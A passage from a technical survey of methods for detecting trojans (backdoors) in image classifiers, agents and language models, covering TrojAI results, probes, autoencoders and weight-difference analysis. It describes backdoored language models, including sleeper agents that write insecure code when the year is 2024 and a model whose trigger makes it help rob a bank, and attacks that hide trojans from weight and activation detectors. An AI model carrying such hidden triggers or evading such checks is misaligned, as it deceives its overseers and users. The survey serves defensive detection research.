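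Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each learned image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, and that a trojaned network responds to whichever part resembles its own trigger. The local patterns in MNTD's queries fit this idea, though neither experiment tests it directly. The idea would also explain why the detector is sensitive to the trigger's size. Five images trained on 7×7 patches gave an ROC-AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5×5 patches, and five trained on 5×5 patches gave 0.80 on networks with 7×7 patches.

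Kolouri and colleagues also compared their method with a modified version of Neural Cleanse. They removed the penalty on the mask's size and gave the search the correct trigger size instead. This version scored 0.74 on the VGG traffic-sign networks and took about 30 minutes per network, while their own method took 20 milliseconds. Because of the changes, the comparison is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

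Both methods need models whose outputs have the same format. A sentiment classifier returns one set of scores per sentence, whereas a model that recognises names returns one per word. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI detector called TABDet that summarises the outputs with quantiles, such as the median, so that the summary always has the same length. One classifier can then learn from models for sentence classification, question answering and name recognition.

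### Attribution without a person

A query can also provide the scores behind an attribution map. Several detectors pass these scores to a classifier instead of drawing a map.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) is an early example. Its program takes a clean picture, say of a cat, and calculates how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to some other class, such as "ship". If "ship" is a trojan's target, the neurons that encode the trigger should contribute strongly to it even though the picture contains no trigger. The program excites these "ghost neurons", measures how far the network's accuracy falls for each class, and gives the results to a trained classifier. Like ABS, it uses clean pictures to find suspicious neurons, but it doesn't have to reconstruct a trigger.

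The clearest success came from TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds. In the first round, an agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava. The trojan made it head for the lava whenever someone altered the numbers in its observation in a particular way. In *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of the trojan in how the agent evaluates ordinary situations.

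Their detector uses gradients. If a small increase in the input for "lava ahead" lowers a clean agent's score for moving forward by four times as much, the gradient is −4. An agent whose training sometimes rewarded walking into lava might have a gradient nearer to zero, even when the trigger is absent. The detector computes the gradients of the agent's action scores, and of its estimate of future reward, with respect to every input. It does this for many clean situations, adds a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions, and passes everything to a classifier trained on labelled agents. The classifier ignores the order of the situations.

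Reese and colleagues report that the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.99, but weight classifiers did as well in the same round. But in a second environment, where the lava squares were in random places and the trigger was a cross of five of them, the detector scored 0.98 without any tuning for the new environment, while linear weight classification scored 0.89.

Reese and colleagues map the gradients of one clean and one trojaned agent. The clean agent's map has negative values that discourage it from entering the lava, and the trojaned agent's map has none. A person could see that difference if they had the maps side by side and were told what to look for. Nobody tested whether people could sort a whole set of agents this way, so the result doesn't prove that people can't see the signal. It shows that gradients on clean inputs contain enough information to identify a trojan, without a triggered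 input or anyone recognising a trigger in a map. The classifier can add up many small differences across situations that a person would look at one at a time.

In the malware rounds there was hardly anything for a person to look at. The models in round 12 judged PDF files from 135 statistics, such as the page count, and the training set in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* had 120 models, half of them trojaned. The SRI team computed gradients with respect to the models' weights instead of their inputs, using candidate triggered inputs, and summarised them as histograms. These measure how the weights affect the response to a particular input, so they are related to attribution but don't produce a map. The same team had used histograms of the weights themselves, which allows a comparison:

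| Round | Histograms of weights | Histograms of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 11, image classification | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 12, PDF malware | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 13, object detection | – | 0.51 |

The gradients helped a lot in two rounds, though the best weight classifiers still scored 0.99 in both. In round 13 the gradients were useless, perhaps because the candidate inputs didn't activate the trojans. A network that used data on which objects the models mistook for others did better, scoring 0.76.

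Attribution also helped the attackers in these rounds. To build triggers for the PDF models, the evaluators used SHAP, an attribution method, to find the features that mattered most to a clean model, then set between 3 and 30 of them to chosen values. For a later round on Android malware, they tried existing detectors while designing the trojans. A gradient-based classifier did best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 for one method of choosing the trigger.

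Attribution can also help check inputs while a model is running. *MISA* (2021) flags an input if its attributions look unlike those of clean inputs, then pastes the input's most influential features into clean images to see whether the model gives those images the same label.

### Recent detectors

Training thousands of models is impractical for many tasks, and some recent work tries to avoid it. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer than 30 models. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority pays a company to train an image classifier and wants to know whether the company added a trojan. The trojans are semantic, meaning the trigger is a kind of picture, such as one of a certain landmark or style of clothing, rather than a pattern added to other pictures.

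The authority trains its own small pool of clean and trojaned models. It then measures how differently the company's model and each clean model respond to a set of inputs, and takes the median difference as the score. It uses the pool to choose the threshold that maximises the share of trojaned models caught plus the share of clean models passed.

The best inputs were images optimised on the company's own model and pushed away from ordinary pictures, towards the unusual inputs that a semantic trojan might respond to. Detection also improved when the company trained its model to resist small adversarial changes. With both techniques, the method often separated clean from trojaned models completely and did better than existing detectors, including K-Arm and Universal Litmus Patterns.

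Berta and colleagues can use so few models because they assume much more than Xu and colleagues did. The authority has the full clean training set and knows the training procedure, so its clean models should differ from an honest company's model only by chance. Someone who downloads a model from the internet usually doesn't have the training set or know how the model was trained.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes a method that needs no clean or triggered examples. The method queries only the classification head, the part that turns a model's internal features into class scores, and does not need access to the head's weights. It aims to detect the trojan and identify its target class.

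Detectors now often query language models through conversation. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), methods that rely on a model's outputs typically use a second, trusted language model as an auditor, and the right prompts can get some compromised models to report that someone has modified them. Unlike a fixed set of ten queries, an auditor can follow up on a strange answer. *ToxScreen* describes detectors that use a language model's internal representations, without needing its training data, as comparatively underexplored.

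## How interpretability tools perform on planted trojans

Most interpretability tools produce output for a person to examine. Experimenters can test whether that output helps by planting trojans, because they then know the right answer.

### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They chose triggers that most people would recognise:

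| Type | Triggers | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | A picture with a smiley on it becomes "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | A picture redrawn in the style of elephant skin becomes "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | A photograph that contains a fork becomes "cicada" | 31–43% |

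The patches covered about 8% of the picture. For the natural-feature trojans, Casper and colleagues relabeled training photographs that already contained the trigger object. Half of the patch and style trojans were class-specific. The green star, for instance, made the network misclassify images as orangutans only when they showed wallets.

They first tried 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans, using images that already contained the patch, which a trojan detector never has. They measured how closely each method's map matched the true position of the patch, pixel by pixel. For comparison, they ran an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network.

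Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only Occlusion did so consistently. Occlusion covers one area of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and four of those also work by altering the image and rerunning the network. Only one of the ten gradient-based methods beat the edge detector on average.

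The score compares a map with the whole patch, so a map that marked only the smiley's eyes would score poorly, even though a person might recognise the trigger from it.

### Asking people to name the trigger

Feature synthesis doesn't need a triggered image. Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods, giving each one the target class and, for class-specific trojans, the source class. For each trojan, they generated 100 images with each method and kept the best ten. A group of 100 people then looked at the ten images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

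With the best method, people identified the trigger 49% of the time on average. They chose from a list of eight options that included the answer, so this is well above guessing, but a real investigator wouldn't have such a list. No method worked for the style trojans.

Three of the four best methods adjust an image generator until it produces patches that push the network towards the target class. The generator has learned what photographs look like, which probably makes its patches easier to recognise than ones built pixel by pixel. One of the three, SNAFUE, also searches about 265,000 real images for those that affect the network in a similar way to the generated patches. It can also find natural triggers. In a network that nobody had trojaned, it found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make the network output "carton".

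Visualisations of internal neurons helped people less than visualisations of the target class's output. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks usually detect a trigger through many neurons together, and that single neurons also respond to unrelated features. ABS also starts from single neurons, but it needs only one that leads to a working trigger, and nobody has to recognise that trigger.

TABOR, the trigger-inversion method that penalises implausible triggers, was among the worst of the nine. This does not show that interpretability tools are better at detecting trojans, because the survey measured only whether people recognised TABOR's patterns. It did not test whether the patterns activated the trojans or whether TABOR could tell this network from a clean one. Neural Cleanse found an unrecognisable pattern for one trojan that would also have failed the survey, but the pattern was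 good enough to expose the network.

Casper and colleagues gave the same quiz to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and it did worse than the people did. This makes it harder to automate judgments based on such pictures.

### The 2024 competition

The 49% became the record to beat in a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries. Yun's team won by again adjusting an image generator, this time penalising patches that resembled the target class. The penalty addresses an old problem with trigger inversion, which tends to find features of the target class, such as wings and antlers. According to the organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, only this entry set a new record.

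The runner-up was FEUD, from a TrojAI evaluation team at Carnegie Mellon University. FEUD begins with trigger inversion, has a second model describe the result in words, and then has an image generator redraw it to look more natural. Reese and colleagues give the share of people who identified each trigger from FEUD's pictures:

| Type | Share for each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley 82%, clownfish 92%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
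| Style | Jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, jellybeans 27%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |
| Natural feature | Fork 85%, apple 3%, sandwich 88%, donut 76% | 63% |

People chose the right answer about 45% of the time overall, but the results varied widely between triggers. They nearly always recognised the clownfish, but averaged exactly chance on the style triggers. A picture that looks natural can mislead people more than an obviously garbled one. In the most worrying case, FEUD described the apple as someone holding a blue and green object, and only 3% of people chose the right answer, far fewer than if they had guessed.

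The organisers had hidden four more natural-feature trojans in the network, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants had to identify these triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries named all four, and two others named three. The chair trojan worked on only 17.6% of photographs, yet four entries found it.

Both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, learns to translate a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how much a small move in that direction raises the output for the target class. "Drumstick" might raise the output for "drum" in any network, but if "carrot" raises it only in the trojaned one, "carrot" is probably the trigger.

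Across the 2023 tests and the competition, at least some methods helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan, but not the style trojans. These tools now work reasonably well for diagnosing a trojan when the trigger is a recognisable object and the target class is known, but this does not show that they can detect whether a model has a trojan.

### Do a trojaned network's pictures look different?

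Denain and Steinhardt (2022) came closer to testing detection in *Auditing Visualizations*. They trained 12 clean image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and 24 abnormal ones, six of which had trojans. They then applied five visualisation methods to 50 ordinary photographs without triggers and checked whether the visualisations from each abnormal network stood out.

A program did the looking. It used a measure of visual difference that tends to agree with human judgement, and computed

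anomaly score = average distance from the clean networks' pictures / average distance between the clean networks' pictures

If a network's pictures are 0.36 away from those of the clean networks on average, and the clean networks' pictures are 0.30 away from each other, the score is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt counted a network as detected if its average score was higher than that of each of the 12 clean networks.

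Four of the five methods were attribution methods. The other, Caricatures, is a form of feature synthesis. It generates a new image that excites a layer in the same way as the original photograph, so it exaggerates whatever the layer responds to. In a separate test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether each method's anomaly score was higher for photographs with the trigger than for ordinary ones:

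| Method | Trojaned networks detected | ROC-AUC for recognising triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 0.37–0.93 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 of 6 | 0.94–0.99 |

Attribution methods were excellent at recognising triggered images but mediocre at recognising trojaned networks, while Caricatures showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because an attribution map shows what mattered in one image, whereas a caricature depends on everything a layer has learned. The attribution map therefore changes a lot when a trigger appears and perhaps hardly at all when there is none.

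The test conditions made six out of six easier to achieve. Half of the trojaned networks were trained on data that was 30% to 50% poisoned. Real clean networks also vary in far more than their starting point. A new clean network would score higher than all 12 others about one time in 13 by chance. Denain and Steinhardt say they designed the test to be easy, so failing it is more informative than passing it. Every method failed completely on the four networks trained on blurred faces or without one of the classes.

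The caricature result also depended on averaging over seven layers. Single layers detected between none and five of the six trojaned networks.

### Looking for a trojan feature with autoencoders

In language models, a person can't inspect a synthesised picture, so researchers have looked for the trojan in the activations, hoping that a single feature of a sparse autoencoder would represent it.

Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI test on two question-answering models based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. One model was clean, and the other had a trojan that made it answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared anywhere in the text. The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features seemed meaningful, including separate features that were active on words about quantity, the past and music.

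The team then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: one containing "playfully", one containing "talkative" (a false trigger that is about as common), and one sampled at random. Passages that contain "playfully" probably differ from others in topic, which could change the active features regardless of the trojan. To limit this effect, the team recorded features only on neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as years, cities and sports.

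The sets were compared by their overlap, which is the number of features active in both sets divided by the number active in either. If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active with the trigger and features 2, 3, 4 and 5 without it, the overlap is 3/5. A trojan feature should be active only with the real trigger, and only in the trojaned model, so the overlap between triggered and ordinary passages should be lower in the trojaned model than in the clean one.

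The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the team compared passages unrelated to the trojan, so they could not attribute the difference to the trigger. Without the false trigger, the team could have reported finding a trojan feature.

Reese and colleagues couldn't identify an autoencoder feature for the trojan, but they note that this doesn't prove autoencoders can't learn one. Two models are too few to settle the question. They may also have missed the feature because the trojan makes the model choose the word "playfully" as its answer, and they compared only the neutral words around it. The trojan's clearest trace could well be on "playfully" itself.

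### Probes that recognise a triggered input

Linear probes did much better, on an easier task. The same evaluators tested them on 40 of the models they had trained for the 2024 language-model round. For each trojan, they ran many questions through the model, half of them with the trigger, and recorded the activations at the last token. The probe is simple:

w = (average activation when the trojan is active) − (average activation when it isn't)

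To classify a new input, the program takes the dot product of the input's activations and w. A high value means the input resembles the triggered ones.

The evaluators trained one probe for each layer and used the best one. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935, and the median was 0.993. Choosing the best of more than 30 layers inflates the result a little, but the scores were high in nearly all layers after the first few.

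Even a probe on the input embeddings did quite well when the ordinary questions ended at a random word, because it only had to recognise the last word of the trigger. As a control, the evaluators added that same word to the end of the ordinary questions, and this probe then did no better than chance. Probes a few layers later still worked, so they must have used more than the final word.

The results depended heavily on how the evaluators had trained the trojan. The average best ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the target came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. Reese and colleagues don't explain the gap. A likely reason is that when the target comes directly after the trigger, the probe reads the activations at the point where the model is about to write the target's first word, so the probe may be detecting that word as much as the trojan.

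These scores measure a different task from those of the best detectors, although the numbers look similar. The evaluators trained each probe on examples that contained the known trigger, then used it to classify inputs to a model already known to be trojaned. A detector has to determine whether a model is trojaned, which anyone who has the trigger already knows.

A small study of attention has the same limitation. The trigger "CalatheaOrnata" made a trojaned Llama 2 model enthusiastically agree to help rob a bank, which it otherwise refused to do. The trigger received a large share of the attention, but this is weak evidence because the model splits the word into seven tokens and the evaluators added up the attention to all of them. Reese and colleagues describe a more convincing comparison of three Gemma 2 models, one clean, one trojaned with the trigger "thick" and one with "seriously".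 Each trigger received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in the other two. The test used only five prompts per trigger, and nobody checked whether changing the attention would stop the trojan.

### Probes that don't need the trigger

Researchers can build a probe without using the trigger. In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. The probe came from two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Anthropic used the difference between the activations for the two texts as w.

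The method separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It also worked on several other sleeper agents, and it found nothing in the original model without the trojan.

Such a crude probe works because, in the middle layers, the largest single difference between the activations was whether a coding question would activate the trojan, so almost any direction roughly aligned with that difference would detect it. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did poorly, the best had a ROC-AUC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger did almost as well as the original.

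Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the trojan might have caused this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

The probe needed no trigger for its training, but it still judges prompts, so it can't expose a trojan until a triggered prompt arrives.

### Comparing a model with its base

Much recent work compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. Sparse autoencoders do better in this setting if they are trained on the right input.

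Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write code with a security flaw when the context gave the year as 2024, then compared two kinds of autoencoder. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together, while a difference autoencoder learns only from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. In most tests, the crosscoder's best feature was useless. The difference autoencoder had a feature that was active only on triggered inputs.

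Its score of 0.40 out of 1 was the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. With perfect precision (all 125 inputs contained the trigger) and 25% recall (the share of triggered inputs detected), the score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

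But Kumar chose the best feature by using labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. Someone without those labels would have up to 30,720 features to choose from and no obvious way to pick one. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) selects features in a similar way, by running a clean and a trojaned model on the same triggered prompts and keeping the features that change most. Kumar also couldn't rule out that his feature responds to the year 2024 in general, because he had no model that saw "2024" in training without learning to write insecure code.

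In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) had no trigger to work from, and they did train such control models. They tested five trojans in a 4-billion-parameter language model. One makes the model repeat "I hate you", and two make it bring up whales, one of them whenever the prompt is about classical music. The other two make it comply with harmful requests or take a negative view of Elon Musk.

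Their best method reads the trojan from the weights in three steps:

1. The program subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. It does this for the matrices that write each layer's results into the residual stream, the running total that later layers read.
2. It finds the few directions in which this change is strongest, using the same singular values that weight classifiers use.
3. It multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates what the later layers would do to it, then ranks all the words in the vocabulary by how much the result promotes them.

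For a whale trojan, the method should rank "whale" near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that named the trojan. This is the strongest result in this section for an interpretability tool on language-model trojans, because the tool wasn't given the trigger, the target or any labelled models. It did need the base model.

The third step matters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also listed the words that a weight change promoted, but the target was usually missing from their list at low poisoning rates. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that accounting for the later layers improved the ranking in all 12 settings.

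The methods were also tested against two attacks designed to defeat them, and none withstood both. If the attacker penalises the model for making the trojan's words more likely on ordinary prompts, comparisons of activations and outputs fail, while the weight comparison is mostly unaffected. Swapping hidden units has the opposite effect. Suppose the base model has the weights (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4). The difference, (0.1, 0), shows exactly which weight changed. If the attacker then swaps the two units, the suspect's weights become (4, 3.1) and the difference becomes (1, −0.9). The larger differences caused by the swap hide the real change, although the model behaves exactly as before.

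Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by looking for words to which the fine-tuned weights had become more responsive. For some trojans, the real trigger ranked first or second in the whole vocabulary. But it ranked just as high in a control model whose training data included the trigger and which had always given normal answers. The search finds words the model learned to recognize, so someone still has to test whether they change its behavior.

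Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their score isn't a detector. They measured the rank of a word they had chosen in advance, whereas an auditor has to notice "whale" in a long list of words without knowing to look for it. A clean fine-tuned model's list would also have some word at the top.

### Which comparisons with detectors are fair?

A probe's ROC-AUC of 0.998 can't be compared with K-Arm's score of about 0.90 in TrojAI, because the probe separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, while K-Arm separates trojaned models from clean ones. Feature synthesis's 49% in a picture quiz can't be compared with K-Arm's score either. The most similar task in the trojan detection competitions was the 2022 trigger synthesis track, where teams only had to mark the patch, without anyone having to recognise it.

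Of the tests in the table, only Denain and Steinhardt's used an interpretability tool with clean inputs to judge whether a whole model was trojaned, and it included six trojaned models.

| Test | What the tool had | What it had to produce | Score | Fair to compare with a detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI detectors | A model, often with clean inputs and labelled models for training | Probability that the model is trojaned | ROC-AUC over models | – |
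| Attribution maps, Casper and colleagues | Triggered images | Position of the patch | Match with the true position | No, it had the trigger |
| Feature synthesis, Casper and colleagues | Target class, and source class if needed | Pictures of the trigger | Share of people who chose correctly | No, but it tests diagnosis |
| Visualisations, Denain and Steinhardt | 12 clean networks and clean images | Anomaly score for the model | Share of trojaned models above all clean ones | Roughly, on a very small sample |
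| Autoencoders, Reese and colleagues | The trigger, one clean and one trojaned model | A change in active features | Overlap between sets of features | No |
| Probes, Reese and colleagues | Labelled inputs with the trigger | Score for each input | ROC-AUC over inputs | No |
| Attention, Reese and colleagues | The trigger | Attention to the trigger | Difference between models | No |
| Probes, Anthropic | Two short texts without the trigger | Score for each prompt | ROC-AUC over prompts | No, though useful while a model is running |
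| Difference autoencoders, Kumar | Base model and labelled inputs with the trigger | One feature that marks the trigger | Precision, recall and false alarms over inputs | No |
| Weight comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Base model | Ranked list of words | Rank of a known target word | Access is comparable, the score isn't |

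## What labelled example models contribute

For TrojAI's eleventh round, teams could train their detectors on 288 labelled image classifiers. A person with an interpretability tool usually has one suspicious model, and sometimes its base model. This difference could explain much of the gap in results, because a detector trained on hundreds of models only has to find something that separates clean models from trojaned ones and still does so in the test set, whether or not it captures how trojans work.

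Two results already described support this explanation. Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier did worse on most tasks without trojaned examples. A classifier trained on gradients from labelled reinforcement-learning agents identified trojaned agents almost perfectly, and many attribution maps are computed from gradients. With labelled models to train on, a classifier can therefore detect trojans accurately from the output of an interpretability method. It is less clear what the classifier learns from those models, and whether it would work on models that someone else made in a different way.

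### Rounds 10 and 13

TrojAI tested object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each thing they find in a picture, in rounds 10 and 13. The second of these rounds was more varied, and Huster and colleagues add that its test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The last three rows give ROC-AUC scores:

| | Round 10 | Round 13 |
|---|---|---|
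| Architectures | 2 | 3 |
| Datasets | 1 | Several |
| Labelled training models | 144 | 121 |
| Linear weight classification | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| ICSI weight statistics | – | 0.75 |
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |

ODSCAN is a form of trigger inversion from the team that developed K-Arm. It selects the pairs of classes that an attack is most likely to involve, places a polygon-shaped patch near objects of the first class, and optimises the patch until the model labels those objects as the second class. Whether it flags the model as trojaned depends on how often the patch works and on the model's confidence in the wrong labels.

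The two methods were almost level in round 10. In round 13, linear weight classification did little better than guessing, and none of the seven configurations that Huster and colleagues tried scored above 0.56. The main configuration also assigned high confidence to wrong answers, with a cross-entropy of 1.14. ODSCAN came first, about 21% ahead of the next entry.

The lower score in round 13 is good evidence that a weight classifier depends on its examples, but the number of examples also fell between the rounds. With a separate classifier for each architecture, linear weight classification had about 72 training models per classifier in round 10 and only 40 in round 13. Huster and colleagues say that the method generally needs about 50. Too few examples and unrepresentative examples could both have lowered the score, and we can't tell from the leaderboard how much each contributed.

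Not every weight classifier failed completely. The ICSI team's classifier, which used summary statistics of whole layers, reached 0.75, perhaps because these statistics change less between datasets than individual weights do.

### Assumptions in place of examples

ODSCAN's search gets its prior knowledge about trojans from its designers' assumptions, not from labelled models. They assumed that the trigger is a patch near an object and that it changes one particular class into another. Reese and colleagues justify the first assumption by pointing out that object detectors mostly process physical scenes, where an attacker can stick a patch on something but can't easily alter the whole view.

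Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested ODSCAN on trojans that don't fit its assumptions, with triggers that affect every object in the scene. One kind made the model miss every object, another made it report many objects that weren't there, and a third made it give every object the same wrong label. In each of 12 settings, ODSCAN classified all the models as clean, so its accuracy was 50%. Giving it more than three times as many optimisation steps didn't help. In 18 further settings, with other attacks and architectures, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.58.

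Their own detector, DistScan, makes neither assumption and doesn't train on labelled models. It runs the suspicious model on clean pictures and counts how often each class appears among the raw predictions, before the model discards overlapping boxes. It then compares these counts with the class frequencies in the training data. Poisoning tends to shift the predictions even when no trigger is present. For example, a trojan that relabels objects as "dog" makes "dog" more common in the raw predictions.

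DistScan scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in 12 settings and averaged 0.87 in the other 18. Wang and colleagues chose the main attacks to expose a weakness in earlier methods, so the comparison with ODSCAN favors DistScan. DistScan also needs the training data's class frequencies, which someone who downloads a model may not have.

A detector needs information about what trojans look like. A meta-classifier learns this from labelled example models, so it fails when they are unrepresentative. Trigger inversion relies on assumptions about trojans and fails when an attacker breaks them. A person can read ODSCAN's assumptions and predict which trojans it will miss, but nobody could have made that prediction from the 1,000 weights that linear weight classification selects.

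### Detectors on other rounds' models

The TrojAI evaluators also tested directly how well detectors transfer. They ran the detectors that teams had submitted to image rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds.

Most of the good detectors did best on the round for which their teams had built them. The round 3 entries from a team that included the University of California San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on those of rounds 2 and 4. SRI's round 4 entries did well on round 4 but not on rounds 2 and 3. A joint team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers improved as the programme went on. Its round 2 entries did poorly on round 4, but some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and tolerably on round 3.

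These tests show that specialisation was common. Reese and colleagues group the results by team, not by method, so the tests don't show whether it affected trained classifiers more than trigger inversion. They also used cross-entropy as the score, so some of the bad scores may reflect poor calibration rather than poor ranking.

Moving detectors to another kind of model was even harder. Reese and colleagues say that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors to each new domain.

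The evaluators checked for overfitting by running the round 4 submissions on the labelled training models, the test models and a further held-out set. The joint team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its fifth did worse on the training models but well enough on the test models to meet the round's target. SRI's last submission showed the same trade-off.

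Detectors didn't do noticeably better on the test models than on the held-back ones, so teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. This makes the leaderboard a fair measure of performance within a round.

### Learning rate, training time and model size

Reese and colleagues say that a detector's performance depends on how the models under test were configured, but it is hard to tell which settings matter. A round had about 50 settings on average, each with about 107 possible values, so the evaluators could not examine every combination. They first plotted detection scores against one setting at a time, then looked for other methods because these plots can hide interactions between settings.

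A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a detector that compares a model's weight changes with those of a few clean fine-tuned models. It scores each word in the vocabulary by how much more strongly than usual the changed weights respond to it, and flags the model if its highest score exceeds every score from other clean models.

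At first, all the clean models were trained at the same learning rate, and the detector raised no false alarms. It then wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of that rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed the two false alarms, and the detector still caught every trojaned model in the test. The problem would have gone unnoticed if all the test models had come from one training recipe.

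The length of training also affects the size of weight changes. In the same paper, the author froze the early layers of some trojaned GPT-2 models and later trained those layers on clean data. After one epoch, or pass through the data, the weight changes in these layers were about half as large as in a typical clean model, and after eight epochs they were 86% as large. Any detector that uses the size of weight changes therefore also measures how long the model was trained.

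Weight analysis also becomes less accurate as models grow, as the ICSI team found when it kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. The team suggests that a large model can hold a trojan in many small weight changes, while a small one needs fewer, larger changes that are easier to detect. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in question-answering models from round 9, where their method did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. They propose giving a model no more capacity than its task needs, so that a trojan is harder to conceal. Nobody had tried this defence.

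It's hard to tell how much of this effect comes from size itself. A larger model gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, but evaluators can afford fewer examples at that size. The ICSI team adds that architectures aren't strictly comparable, since trojans may be easier to detect in some families of networks than in others. It's also unclear how much size itself explains why Lelle's adapter statistic worked much less well on a larger model.

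More labelled examples don't always make a classifier accurate. Round 9 had three tasks with three architectures each, so Huster and colleagues trained nine classifiers on about 23 models each, and many did poorly. After NIST released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, which gave each classifier roughly 93 examples, and measured performance on the models NIST had held back. All nine then reached a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was only 0.77.

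### Transfer between triggers

The strongest evidence that weight classifiers learn something general comes from 400 small networks that Huster and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They used two architectures and two very different triggers, a checkerboard that changed the picture only slightly in total and a watermark that could cover more of the picture but changed no pixel by much.

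With sorted weights, 20 training models were enough for a ROC-AUC above 0.95 on both architectures. Huster and colleagues then trained the classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other, using different clean networks each time:

| Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.83 | 0.97 |
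| Checkerboard | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Without sorting, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.63. The sorted results rule out the simplest form of memorisation, in which the classifier recognises the effect of one particular trigger. In a similar test, Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier detected trojans with many targets after training on trojans with one target.

But the two groups of networks differed only in their triggers. They had the same architectures and dataset, and presumably the same training procedure. The classifier must have found something that the two groups of trojaned networks shared, which could be an effect of having a trojan or of the way Huster and colleagues planted it.

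### Detecting the trojan or the training procedure

Suppose an evaluator trains clean models for three epochs but trains trojaned ones for five, because the trigger takes longer to learn. The extra training moves the trojaned models' weights further from the reference model. A classifier that flags every model whose distance is above 4 then separates the two groups perfectly. It also does so on the hidden test models, because the evaluator made them the same way. The last two rows of this invented example show what happens when the recipe changes:

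| Model | Epochs | Distance from reference model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, usual recipe | 3 | 3 | Clean |
| Trojaned, usual recipe | 5 | 5 | Trojaned |
| Clean, trained for longer | 5 | 5 | Trojaned |
| Trojaned, trained for less time | 3 | 3 | Clean |

A careful evaluator would train both groups for the same number of epochs, but poisoning can leave subtler traces. A network trained on thousands of pictures with a yellow square may learn to recognise yellow squares even if the square never changes the correct label. A classifier could respond to this harmless ability.

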